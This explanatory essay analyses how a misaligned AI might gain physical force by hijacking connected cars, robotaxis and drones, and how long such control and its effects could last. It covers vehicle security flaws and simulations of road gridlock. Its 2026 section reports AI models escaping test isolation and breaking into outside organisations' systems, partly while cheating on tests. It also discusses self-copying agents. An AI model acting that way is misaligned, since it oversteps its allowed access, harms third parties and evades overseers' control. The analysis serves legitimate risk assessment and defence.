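# What hijacked civilian vehicles and drones could physically accomplish, and for how long

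## Why physical force matters to an AI that attacks through networks

Many cars, taxis, trucks and drones now take instructions over a network. A connected car has its own internet link but usually still has a human driver, while a robotaxi drives itself under remote supervision by its operator's staff. Anyone who gains control of the company servers behind such a fleet may also gain some control over what the machines do. This possibility matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In one hypothetical, an AI breaks into computer networks, takes over other people's vehicles and drones, and so gains physical force it did not have before.

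The AI in this hypothetical is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It has no soldiers, depots or workshops, but it might obtain borrowed force, which is physical force exerted through machines that the attacker controls remotely but does not own, supply or repair. There is no public record of an AI doing this with a fleet of vehicles or drones.

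The duration of physical force from hijacked machines can be measured in three ways. The cyber window is how long an attacker can command the systems it broke into before defenders cut it off. Control time is how long the attacker controls a particular machine. Effect time is how long the disruption or damage lasts, including recovery after control has ended, and some effects, such as deaths, are permanent. If an attacker commands a truck for two minutes and stops it across a road, and a towing crew needs three hours to clear the lanes, control time is two minutes and effect time is three hours. The cyber window may have been open for weeks beforehand.

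Stopping the truck is an overt use, which reveals the hijacking at once. Covert use leaves the owner unaware, as when an intruder reads a car's location history and changes nothing. Once defenders know about a hijacking, they will try to cut off the attacker's access, so an attacker that uses force openly will usually lose access sooner.

### Why network attacks tend to fade

The interest in physical force comes largely from an argument about states. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", and many writers at the time shared his alarm. The political scientist Erik Gartzke responded in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013). He accepted that attackers could shut down power grids or close airports and do the victim great harm, but argued that it was a mistake to infer that they would do so without asking what they would gain. Pedestrians cross in front of waiting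 cars, even though a driver could kill them by tapping the accelerator, because drivers have nothing to gain from killing them.

Gartzke says force can serve a political end in two ways. It can punish the victim, who then gives way to avoid more harm, or it can conquer, by seizing and holding people and resources in a particular place. Network attacks cannot occupy anything. They also punish poorly, because punishment works when the harm is large and lasting, and engineers can repair most damage from these attacks quickly and cheaply. Conceding would not recover what the victim lost during an outage, so that loss gives it little reason to concede.

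To extort something by threatening a phone network, an attacker also has to prove that it can switch the network off, and the proof shows the owner that there is a weakness to repair. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose". By contrast, other countries learned in the 1990s that the United States had stealth aircraft, and that knowledge did little to make the aircraft less effective. Anonymity also hinders coercion, because a victim cannot surrender to an attacker it cannot identify, although many writers count anonymity as an advantage for the attacker.

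That leaves the "soft kill", which disables a target temporarily. The target then recovers unless somebody takes advantage while it is disabled. Gartzke illustrates this by imagining that the Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 had carried "delay bombs", which disabled ships for hours, days or possibly weeks. Japan would have brought a total war on itself while barely delaying the American response, and the raid would have made sense only as the prelude to an invasion. Gartzke concludes that cyberwar mostly helps states that already have strong armed forces, because they can follow it up with physical force.

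By this reasoning, a misaligned AI with no armed forces would be in the worst position of all. It could cause expensive disruption, but people would then make repairs and be on their guard. However, Gartzke reasons from the logic of war and a few episodes, such as the 2007 attacks on Estonia, and gives no measured repair times. The theory also concerns actors who want political concessions or a lasting shift in national power, and a misaligned AI might need neither. It would probably still have to convert a temporary advantage into something that lasts.

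In *A matter of time* (2018), Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that cyberweapons are transitory, meaning that they can cause harm only for a limited time. Smeets warns in a note against confusing this with the idea that their effects are temporary. An intruder may lose access within a minute and leave damage that takes months to repair, or keep access for years and do no damage. The cyber window and control time concern how long an attacker can cause harm, which is Smeets's subject, while effect time concerns how long the harm lasts, which is Gartzke's.

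The ability to cause harm fades because it usually depends on a flaw in someone else's system that the owner can correct. A programmer introduces the flaw, someone discovers it, the vendor learns of it and issues a patch (a software change that removes it), and owners install the patch. This order can vary, except that a flaw must exist before anyone can exploit it and a vendor must know of it before releasing a patch. Owners may install a patch long after its release, since careful owners first test whether it breaks anything else. Smeets therefore attributes differences in how long the ability lasts partly to technical features (the type of flaw, the access and the malicious code) and partly to who is attacking and who is defending.

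"Transitory" covers a wide range of durations. Some writers hold that a cyberweapon works only once. Hall and Rowe object in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that an attacker can strike again while defenders detect the attack, find the flaw, and write and install a patch. Covert access can last much longer. Smeets cites the Equation Group, a spying operation that went undetected for 14 years. Attackers face short windows mainly when they act overtly, and ramming a target or blocking a road is highly overt.

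Scholars disagree about whether a perishable weapon leads its holder to wait or to strike early. Smeets cites Martin Libicki, who argues that such a weapon, like surprise, is best saved for when it is most needed, and Andrew Krepinevich, who expects holders to strike before the advantage disappears. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev argue that the timing depends on the type of capability and on whether the stakes stay constant. An attacker with hijacked vehicles would face the same choice, because after the first obvious misuse of a fleet, it could lose all the machines it had not yet used.

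### Whether a network attacker needs physical force at all

Smeets also co-wrote one of the most serious replies to Gartzke. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (Harknett and Smeets, 2020) calls Gartzke's thesis "both correct and misplaced". Harknett and Smeets agree that what states do to each other over networks is neither war nor coercion. But states can gain an advantage in other ways, which Harknett and Smeets think scholars missed by studying single attacks. They study campaigns, which are series of coordinated operations whose results add up over time. A state might steal parts of a missile-defence design from firms in several countries and skip years of development, though no single theft amounts to much. Stolen personal records also keep their value, since names and birthplaces rarely change. Such gradual losses are harder to notice than one large attack.

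Lucas Kello made a related complaint in 2013, that a framework built around war overlooks harms that fall between war and peace. *Correspondence*, an exchange between Jon Lindsay and Kello, contrasts this complaint with Gartzke's view.

If Harknett and Smeets are right, a misaligned AI might gain a great deal by accumulating money, data or computing power, without hijacking any vehicles. Openly hijacking cars would then make little sense, because it would expose an intrusion that was working. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, worries about this kind of accumulation. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, he says that recent break-ins show that AI agents are willing to "grab useful resources".

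The reply answers the objection only partly. Harknett and Smeets offer it as a proposition to investigate, and they allow that a campaign run with strategic intent may fail. Their main case is China, which has the factories and engineers to turn a stolen design into a product. An AI without these would have to hire, persuade or deceive people who have them. Defenders can also unplug machines or close a data centre, and stolen data cannot stop a technician from reaching a switch. Physical force matters most when an attacker's position depends on what people on site do with the equipment.

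### What AI systems did in 2026

AIs have already taken the first step of the hypothetical, breaking into an outside network without anyone directing them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test in July escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. OpenAI reported another case from tests run by an outside vendor, Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents the institute was testing had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

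These events show that an AI's intrusion can escape its victim's notice for longer than talk of fleeting cyberweapons might suggest. The models broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and when the company contacted the victims in late July, the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Going undetected for months does not mean the models kept control for months, since each test run ended.

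These cases provide less evidence about motive. OpenAI traces its models' behaviour largely to attempts to cheat on a difficult test, and calls the actions misaligned with the assigned tasks. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own; its models had been told that they were in a simulation, although one continued after recognising that its target was real. The announcements should not all be counted as separate escapes. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed breaches by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models in its tests to a single issue. The July intrusion into Hugging Face differed because the models defeated the barriers themselves. In these cases, the laboratories describe access to servers, credentials and data, with no moving machinery involved.

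### The puzzle of borrowed force

Hijacked vehicles seem to solve Gartzke's problem by giving a network attack a physical follow-up. The vehicles are heavy, and they are already on the streets, so an attacker would not have to build or ship them.

An attacker needs physical force to follow up a network attack because its access is brief, but it commands hijacked machines through that same access. Gartzke compares network attacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared trenches but still needed infantry to advance through the gap. Hijacked machines are like infantry that halts when the guns stop firing, because once defenders cut off the access, the attacker can no longer give them new orders.

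Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that even an armed robot beyond human control needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. They write that a single rogue machine is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. They worry much more about an AI agent that copies itself across many networks, because it would need no fuel and defenders would have to find every copy to be sure they had removed it. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they acknowledge that running a large model across scattered computers would be slow and awkward.

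Their argument directly challenges the idea that an AI could attack through networks only for a short time. It gives weaker support to the idea that an AI could keep control of hijacked vehicles, because the AI can survive and still lose access to a given fleet. Copies of an agent might persist on a thousand servers while a robotaxi company repairs the flaw they used and regains control of its cars. The agent could look for another way in, but even if it kept finding one, the company would control the cars between attacks.

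The effects of hijacking a machine could still outlast the attacker's control of it. A wrecked bridge support or a closed runway may remain a problem after control ends, a machine may keep following its last instructions for a while, and an attacker might use a few hours of physical force to obtain something it can keep. A paper on hijacked robots from RAND, an American policy research organisation, bears on this last possibility. All three possibilities depend on physical details, such as how much charge a battery holds and how soon a tow truck arrives.

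### The available evidence

Evidence about hijacked fleets is indirect, and different kinds support different conclusions. Accidents and outages show what happens when vehicles stop or fail in real traffic and crews respond, but nobody in those cases was trying to prolong the trouble. Security researchers have shown that outsiders can reach certain vehicle functions, but they usually work on a few vehicles, and the vendor may since have repaired the flaw. Simulations can cover thousands of vehicles, but their results depend on assumptions about how drivers and authorities react. Crisis exercises record what participants thought a government should do; *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such sessions on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attacks by people with vehicles and drones provide the clearest evidence of physical harm, but the attacker was generally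 driving the vehicle or had brought the drone, so nobody could end the attack by closing a network connection.

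## What remote access to a vehicle or drone allows

When an owner unlocks a connected car from a phone, the app usually sends the request to the manufacturer's back end, the company servers that send commands and updates to a fleet. The back end then passes the command to a modem in the car. The few available commands typically include locating the car, locking and unlocking it, sounding the horn, and starting or stopping the engine. Someone who breaks into the back end may be able to issue these commands to every car it serves, but they do not include steering or braking.

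"Hacking a car" can mean very different things. An intruder might only read data. One with more control might disable the car or interfere with the steering while a person drives. If the machine is a robotaxi or a drone, such an intruder might send it to a destination of their choice.

Machines that allow more remote control are much rarer. Practically all new cars now have an internet link, according to Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You*. People buy roughly 90 million new vehicles a year, so there are probably hundreds of millions of connected cars. There are probably only thousands or low tens of thousands of robotaxis.

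### Reading location and data

In November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes how it gave them access to all the vehicles and customer accounts in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could retrieve a car's location history for the past year, accurate to within five metres and updated each time the engine started. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report.

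Intruders can also collect data through the infotainment system, the computer that runs the car's screen, maps and music. Tamás Pentz, head of intelligence at the Hungarian company PCA Cyber Security, told McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, that spying frightens him more than anything else an intruder could do with that system, because it may pick up conversations and store the car's routes.

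Reading data has no physical effect, but it is covert, so an attacker can usually keep doing it for longer than they could keep moving or stopping cars.

### Unlocking, starting and immobilising

Through the same flaw, Curry and Shah could have locked, unlocked, started or stopped any of those Subarus. In July 2026 they examined another large manufacturer, which Shah (2026) does not name in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*. An intruder with the access they were seeking could lock and unlock a customer's car, sound its horn and control its engine. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports that the pair broke into the back ends of two manufacturers and could open and start any of the manufacturers' connected cars in several regions. Both flaws are now patched.

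In a similar case from 2025, SecurityWeek reported, the researcher Eaton Zveare used a carmaker's dealer system to track, unlock and start a friend's car. He believed the same method would have worked on any of the brand's models since 2012 that had a standard modem. Researchers generally test only a few cars and infer from the design of the company's systems how much of the fleet is vulnerable. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has shown what would happen if an intruder sent the same command to a million cars at once.

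Remote start lets drivers warm or cool the cabin before a journey. In most cars, the transmission stays in park until someone with a valid key takes over, so even an attacker who started ten thousand engines this way would generally only leave the cars idling where they were parked.

Immobilising a car has a more serious effect, and criminals already do it for money. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Hackers lock out and extort Li Auto EV owners in Russia* that in the autumn of 2026 hackers seized the master accounts of cars in Russia made by Li Auto, a Chinese manufacturer. The master account works as the car's main digital key. The hackers locked the owners out and asked for $500 to $600 to return control. The co-founder of an owners' club knew of at least 20 victims, but the real number is probably larger because many owners do not belong to the club.

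After hackers took over Li Auto owners' accounts in Russia, screens went dark, climate control stopped and some cars would not start, according to the technology site VPNLab's *Li Auto owners in Russia lose cars to account hijacks* (2026). Li Auto's Russian distributor confirmed the account thefts. One owner still drove away using the physical key, so a successful lockout did not completely disable every car. The hackers had to take over each account separately and never controlled the whole fleet.

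This was the second wave, after hackers hijacked Li Auto cars in the same way in July 2025 and demanded more than $3,000. By Gartzke's "use and lose" reasoning, the first wave should have led someone to fix the weakness, yet more than a year later the company was reportedly still working on another way to register exported cars. Overt use ends an attacker's access only if someone can fix the weakness and has enough reason to. A few dozen cars exported to Russia may not have been reason enough, but the manufacturer would face far more pressure if an attacker disabled a city's police cars.

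Some governments worry that a whole fleet could be disabled at once. Norwegian investigators found that the manufacturers of certain Chinese-built electric buses kept remote access to some of the buses' systems through a mobile connection, and Britain and Denmark began their own reviews. According to Carscoops, the Norwegian authorities feared a shutdown and were not worried about anyone driving the buses from abroad. The investigation did not find that anyone had misused the access.

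An attack on one supplier can also affect many owners. In January 2026 hackers attacked the computer systems of Delta, a Russian car-alarm company, and some customers then reported that they could not unlock or start their cars with the phone app.

### A shared flaw in 2.2 million cars

A flaw can affect millions of cars without letting anyone disable them all at once. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego disclosed a weakness in KARR, an anti-theft device that car dealers have installed since 2017, mostly in Southern California. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* puts the number of vulnerable cars at 2.2 million or more, up from an earlier count of 1.4 million. An attacker can use the flaw to lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights and prevent a parked car from starting, but not to stop an engine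 that is already running.

The device communicates by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and the attack works only within about five yards. An attacker therefore needs a transmitter near each car, whereas the Subaru flaw let an attacker send commands to cars in three countries from anywhere with an internet connection.

The KARR flaw was much harder to repair than Subaru's. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* that they told KARR about the problem on 21 January 2025. The company took some early steps and released an update for all affected cars on 20 July 2026, 18 months after the report. Each owner has to install the update through an app, but many do not know they have the device, because it stays active even when the buyer declines to pay for it. Removing the device means opening the dashboard and cutting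 wires connected to the ignition. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* that KARR said it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car.

The two cases suggest a trade-off for an attacker. A weakness in company servers can give access to an entire fleet, but the company can fix it for every car at once. A weakness in equipment inside the cars can last for years if owners don't install updates, but the attacker may have to approach the cars one by one.

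This also makes counts of flaws a poor guide to danger. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) lists 297 flaws inside vehicles, 45.8 per cent of the total it covers. Seventy per cent of the 297 were in infotainment systems and 9.4 per cent in the unit that connects the car to the outside. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, describes research that traced more than a third of flaws in connected cars to external apps, websites and cloud services. One flaw in a cloud service that commands every car of a brand could be more dangerous than all the infotainment flaws on the list.

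### Why most connected cars cannot be driven from afar

Disabling a car can take a single command, and a one-second delay hardly matters, but driving one remotely requires a continuous stream of well-timed steering, accelerator and brake commands, based on an up-to-date view of the road. Most connected cars do not send live video to their manufacturer, and many have no cameras suited to remote driving. An attacker who could steer such a car remotely would not be able to see the road ahead of it.

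The car's internal layout is another obstacle. Small computers control the engine, brakes and steering, and communicate over an internal network. Manufacturers put barriers between that network and the parts of the car that connect to the internet. According to Carscoops, an attacker would probably have to defeat several layers of security to reach the safety-critical systems, and even then could hardly handle the car as a driver does.

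Some cars also lack a motor that can move the steering on an electronic command, and without one a computer cannot turn the wheel. Cars that can park themselves or stay in lane have this motor, but lane-keeping systems normally use limited force, which a driver can overcome.

These barriers are weakening as manufacturers add more driver assistance. Pentz told McManus that the infotainment system cannot be completely isolated from the rest of the car, because functions such as parking assistance need both the screen and the ability to control the vehicle. Parking assistance therefore gives software a legitimate way to steer the car.

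### Disturbing the steering or brakes while a person drives

Researchers have overcome those barriers in particular cars. At the Black Hat Asia security conference in April 2025, a team from PCAutomotive (now PCA) demonstrated an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. They controlled the doors, wipers, horn and lights over the internet and turned the steering wheel, including while the car was moving. Two American researchers had remotely interfered with a moving Jeep in 2015, and the Leaf attack showed that the problem persisted after a decade of added security.

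An attacker who turned the wheel at a bad moment could cause a serious crash, but would be far from able to drive the car through a city, because a person would still have to start the journey and choose the speed. A frightened driver will also usually press the brake pedal, which in most cars still works if the electronics fail. PCA's method took over one car at a time, so the demonstration is no evidence that anyone could have steered all Leafs at once.

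In a test, researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky began with systems that served a carmaker and found that they could install altered software on the unit linking its cars to the internet, IT-Online reported in November 2025. From there they reached the network that connects the engine, transmission and other parts. If the same route worked on every car of that make, an intruder in those systems could in principle affect how a whole fleet drove. But the report describes only a potential to manipulate critical functions, and what works on one model may fail on another with different computers and messages.

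WardsAuto's *hackers expose cyber threats on pre production bev* reports that engineers from the security company PlaxidityX said they had gained control of an electric car's safety-critical systems through insecure Wi-Fi, shortly before the car was due to enter production. PlaxidityX sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. The manufacturer still had a chance to fix the faults before customers bought the car.

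Pentz knows of no criminal attacks of this sort, and thinks that criminals either lack the technical means or would earn too little from them. Capable AI systems may remove the first obstacle by supplying skills that most criminals do not have. In a 2026 survey of automotive software developers, 83 per cent thought vehicles were likely to be significant targets for hackers within three years. That figure covers hacking in general, most of which will probably involve theft, ransom or data, because these pay better than crashes.

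### Sending a self-driving vehicle somewhere

A robotaxi can already detect the road and drive itself, which spares an attacker the hardest part of the problem. Anyone with the right app can order one to a street corner. An intruder in the operator's dispatch system might do the same with many vehicles at once, since one back end generally serves a whole fleet. This shared dependence also means that one fault can stop many vehicles together, as a robotaxi failure in Wuhan showed.

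If an attacker chooses a car's destination, the software on board still chooses the lane and speed and brakes for pedestrians. Waymo, the largest American operator, says that its remote staff respond when a vehicle's software requests guidance, but do not steer the vehicle. An intruder with the same powers as those staff could give a car false guidance or delay it, but could not drive it into a wall. The attacker would have to change the driving software or feed it false inputs to do that, which is a separate and probably much harder task.

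There are few robotaxis to seize. Waymo's safety recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, probably most of its fleet. The Chinese operators Baidu and Pony.ai each had a little over 1,000 vehicles in 2025. These fleets have been growing. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and Uber and Pony.ai planned to put 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. Even so, the KARR device alone is in about 700 times as many cars as Waymo recalled.

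Newer vehicle designs give people inside less chance to intervene. In July 2026 the US vehicle-safety regulator granted an exemption that lets Amazon's Zoox charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels (auto connected car news, 2026). If one were hijacked, neither a passenger nor a police officer who got in to move it could steer it by hand.

A few companies have built cars that people routinely drive remotely. The German firm Vay, for example, has remote drivers in Las Vegas who deliver rental cars to customers while watching the road through cameras. These cars have the live video and remote controls that ordinary connected cars lack, but there are very few of them.

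The larger group is private cars that can steer themselves through traffic while their owner supervises. In October 2025 US regulators opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas with such software. These cars have the cameras, computing power and motors to drive, and some can already move slowly across a car park with nobody inside. They differ from robotaxis mainly in their software restrictions and need for supervision. If manufacturers remove those restrictions as the technology improves, using over-the-air updates (software sent to vehicles by radio), the number of cars that can travel without a person could jump from thousands to millions.

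### Flying a drone

There are far more civilian drones than robotaxis. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had more than 800,000 drones on its register in 2025. The true US total is higher, because hobbyists need only one registration for all their drones and don't have to register the lightest ones. The world total is certainly in the millions.

Nearly all civilian drones can fly without a pilot on board, but that alone does not make them available to an attacker on the internet. A typical consumer drone is switched off and in storage most of the time. Before it can fly, someone has to charge and insert the battery, unfold the arms, carry the drone outside and turn it on. In flight, it usually takes commands by radio directly from the owner's controller, not through a company's servers. If the radio link fails, most models fly back to their starting point or land.

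An intruder may be able to interfere with a drone that is already flying. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum reported 16 flaws in drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. Some of these flaws let the team crash a drone in mid-flight. Crashing a drone requires much less control than guiding it to a chosen place, just as immobilising a car requires less than driving it. The team tested a handful of models and informed DJI before publishing.

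The drones that most resemble robotaxis belong to organisations. Some police forces, utilities and delivery companies keep drones in docks, where they recharge automatically and take off on instructions sent over a network, with no staff beside them. An intruder in the control software might be able to launch a drone and choose its route, and might reach every drone on the same system. The intruder would still be limited to the organisation's dock locations and the equipment the drones already carried. The FAA's total does not show how many drones work this way. They are probably a small minority, since docks are expensive and for years American operators needed special permission to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight.

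## Blocking roads with stalled vehicles

An attacker who could only stop vehicles would still have some physical power, because stalled vehicles obstruct traffic. The roads could stay blocked even after the attacker lost access to the vehicles.

How badly stalled cars would disrupt a city depends on how many stop. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many connected cars hackers would have to stop at the same moment to break up Manhattan's street network. It does not examine how they would do it, and many remote commands, like those the KARR flaw allowed, cannot stop a moving car. No attacker is known to have stopped cars on this scale, so the evidence comes from simulations and from two accidental stoppages of robotaxis, in Wuhan and San Francisco.

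### Clogging and percolation

Vivek and colleagues first simulated a three-lane road on which drivers kept their distance and changed lanes by standard rules from traffic research. After 100 seconds the researchers froze a random selection of cars, and the other drivers tried to get around them. The researchers repeated the simulation with 1 to 150 cars per kilometre of each lane, and with from none to all of the cars frozen.

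Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the runs. In the other 15 per cent it continued at about 400 vehicles an hour in each lane, whereas a busy motorway lane can carry around 2,000. (A magazine summary swaps these two percentages.) Many of the runs froze far more cars than an attacker is likely to reach, so the 85 per cent is not the chance that a real attack would close a road.

Stalled cars can stop traffic on a road in two ways. The familiar one is clogging, in which a breakdown closes a lane and a queue grows as more drivers arrive and squeeze past. The other is percolation, a term from physics, in which stalled cars in neighbouring lanes stand so close together that they form an unbroken barrier. This closes the road immediately, even in light traffic.

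In the simulations, whether traffic stopped depended on the number of frozen cars per kilometre and hardly at all on the number still moving, suggesting percolation. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) had found the same pattern with disabled self-driving cars, and a second traffic model gave matching results. The finding therefore probably does not depend on the exact rules the simulated drivers follow.

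### The chance that a road is fully blocked

Percolation depends only on where the stalled cars stand, so a fairly simple formula gives its probability. Imagine a two-lane road with one stalled car in each lane. Another driver can weave between them only if they are far enough apart. Vivek and colleagues set the minimum distance, s, at 14 metres, measured along the road between the centres of the two cars. That is twice the 7 metres that a car and the gap behind it take up in dense traffic. If the road has length L and the cars stop at random places, the chance that they stand too close together is

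p = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

On a road 1 km long, s/L is 0.014 and p is about 2.8 per cent.

With n stalled cars in each lane, there are n × n ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other, and a single close pair closes the road. If the pairs are treated as independent, the chance of at least one close pair is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n²)

Six stalled cars in each lane make 36 pairs, which gives a 64 per cent chance that the road is blocked. If crews remove four cars from each lane, 4 pairs remain and the chance falls to 11 per cent. Partial clearance therefore restores much of the flow, although drivers will still have to slow down to get around the remaining cars.

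On average, only one of the 36 pairs closes the road, so a crew that could see the whole road might reopen it by towing a single car.

Wider roads are harder to block, because the barrier has to continue across every lane. For a road with m lanes, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p^(m−1))^(n^m)

For a road 1 km long, it gives these results:

| Stalled cars per km in each lane | Chance of blockage, two lanes | Chance of blockage, three lanes |
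|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | under 1% |
| 4 | 36% | 5% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

On a single-lane road, one stalled car is enough.

The formula closely matched the simulations. Vivek and colleagues also tested it on the recorded positions of real cars from a US government dataset, treating randomly chosen cars as stalled. It matched there too, which suggests that real drivers are spread out randomly enough for the formula to work. The test could not show how drivers and police would react to a real blockage.

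### How many stalled cars would break up Manhattan

The researchers then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For each density of stalled cars, they used it to close streets at random and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another. Up to about 10 stalled cars per kilometre per lane, only small pockets were cut off. At about 13, the network had broken into separate pieces, and the largest was no longer much bigger than the second largest. Above about 20, almost every street was closed.

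Most Manhattan blocks are much shorter than 1 km, so the city's road network would not break up at as low a density of stalled cars as the worked example might suggest. At 13 stalled cars per kilometre per lane, the formula gives a two-lane block 80 metres long a 34 per cent chance of being closed, and one 250 metres long a 70 per cent chance. On an idealised square grid, long routes disappear once about half the links close at random, so a threshold near 13 is plausible.

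Access to emergency services would fall steeply once the road network broke up. Below 10 stalled cars per kilometre per lane, drivers could still reach a hospital or fire station from nearly every junction. Above about 30, they could do so only from the junctions where the hospitals and fire stations stood.

Press coverage of the study mentioned 10 and 20 per cent of cars, and the paper also gives 30 per cent. The percentages differ because they refer to different amounts of traffic. A kilometre of lane holds about 143 cars bumper to bumper, so 13 stalled cars per kilometre are roughly 10 per cent of the most Manhattan's streets could hold. In the middle of the day there are far fewer cars, and the same 13 make up about 30 per cent of them.

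The press figures come from Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), which mainly describes rush hour. Stopping 20 per cent of cars then would freeze traffic completely, while stopping 10 per cent would slow it enough to delay emergency vehicles. The paper estimates that stopping 10 per cent of cars at rush hour would have a better than 40 per cent chance of breaking up the network, and stopping 20 per cent a better than 95 per cent chance.

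Vivek and colleagues chose those shares because each of the four largest carmakers accounted for about 10 per cent of the vehicles registered in New York State. An attacker who stopped every car from two of them would almost certainly break up the network. But registrations include old cars with no internet connection, and a flaw in one manufacturer's servers may not affect all its models. Jesse Silverberg, one of the four researchers, admits in Thomas's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt* that stopping 30 per cent of midday traffic would be difficult.

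As a defence, the researchers also suggest dividing connected cars among many separate networks. If a city had 20 networks, each serving 5 per cent of the cars, a break-in to any one of them would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting the streets into disconnected parts.

### What the model leaves out

The Manhattan calculation covers only the moment after the cars stop, not the queues that then build up behind a blockage and spill into other streets. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, told Georgia Tech that including such effects would probably reduce the number of cars needed "significantly".

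*Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a 2020 follow-up by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, supports this. In its simulations of moving traffic on grids of one-lane roads, blockages soon spread to neighbouring streets. The slowdown depended on how many cars the hackers had stopped, how long ago they had stopped them and the size of the grid. Given enough time, even a small share of stopped cars caused serious gridlock. One-lane roads are the worst case because a single stopped car closes each one, and Manhattan's wider streets would probably take longer to block.

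The follow-up suggests that the speed of recovery is very important, because a number of stalled cars that a city could tolerate for half an hour might paralyse it after several hours. Tow trucks would also have to travel through the same jams. Neither simulation includes anyone removing cars, but some drivers would coast to the kerb, others would push their cars aside, and police would open detours. These responses would make the disruption smaller and shorter than the simulations suggest, while spreading queues would make it larger. The evidence does not show which effect would be stronger.

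Vivek and colleagues also simplified by stopping cars at random locations, whereas a fault can stop them in particular kinds of places, such as junctions. *Urban road network vulnerability and resilience to large-scale attacks* (Vivek and Conner, 2021) found that deliberate attacks on a small fraction of the nodes in Boston's road network disrupted a disproportionately large number of routes. It also presented a way to detect such risks from live traffic data.

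The largest gap is that Vivek and colleagues had no real mass hack to compare with their predictions. They could not use ordinary accidents instead, because New York City has at most about 30 at once. Two robotaxi failures since then allow a partial comparison, but neither was deliberate and both involved far fewer cars than the Manhattan threshold.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping in the streets of Wuhan, a large city in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said 100 or more cars had stopped. Baidu had reportedly deployed more than 500 in the city (Hart, 2026), so about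 a fifth of the local fleet may have stopped.

*萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a retrospective on the failure by the Chinese news site Ifeng, counted 80 to 100 stopped cars on major roads and attributed the stoppage to a lost link with the back end. The loss triggered a minimal-risk stop, the programmed response of a self-driving vehicle that cannot continue safely. The cars stopped where they were, though pulling over would have been better. Baidu had still not published the cause by September.

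The stalled cars caused severe congestion and several rear-end collisions but did not seal off the city. Police reported no injuries. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some of the cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. This fits the percolation model, in which one stalled car does not block a three-lane road.

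One passenger waited about ten minutes, reached customer service through the car's emergency button and got out. Another was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The emergency button and the screen's phone function brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger. The traffic officer in Reuters' report said the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out, which was sensible on a fast elevated road.

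The failure also suggests a risk in cutting off an attacker to end a hijacking. If a fleet's cars stop wherever they are when they lose contact with its back-end servers, an operator that shuts those servers down to expel an intruder may block the roads itself. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require self-driving systems to use their on-board systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. A shutdown could be safer if the cars met that standard.

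The cars blocked roads for hours, but Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was unavailable for months. It stopped taking orders throughout the city on 1 April, and in July most of the cars were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. The consequences reached other cities too. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended authorisation for robotaxis for several months before restoring it in July.

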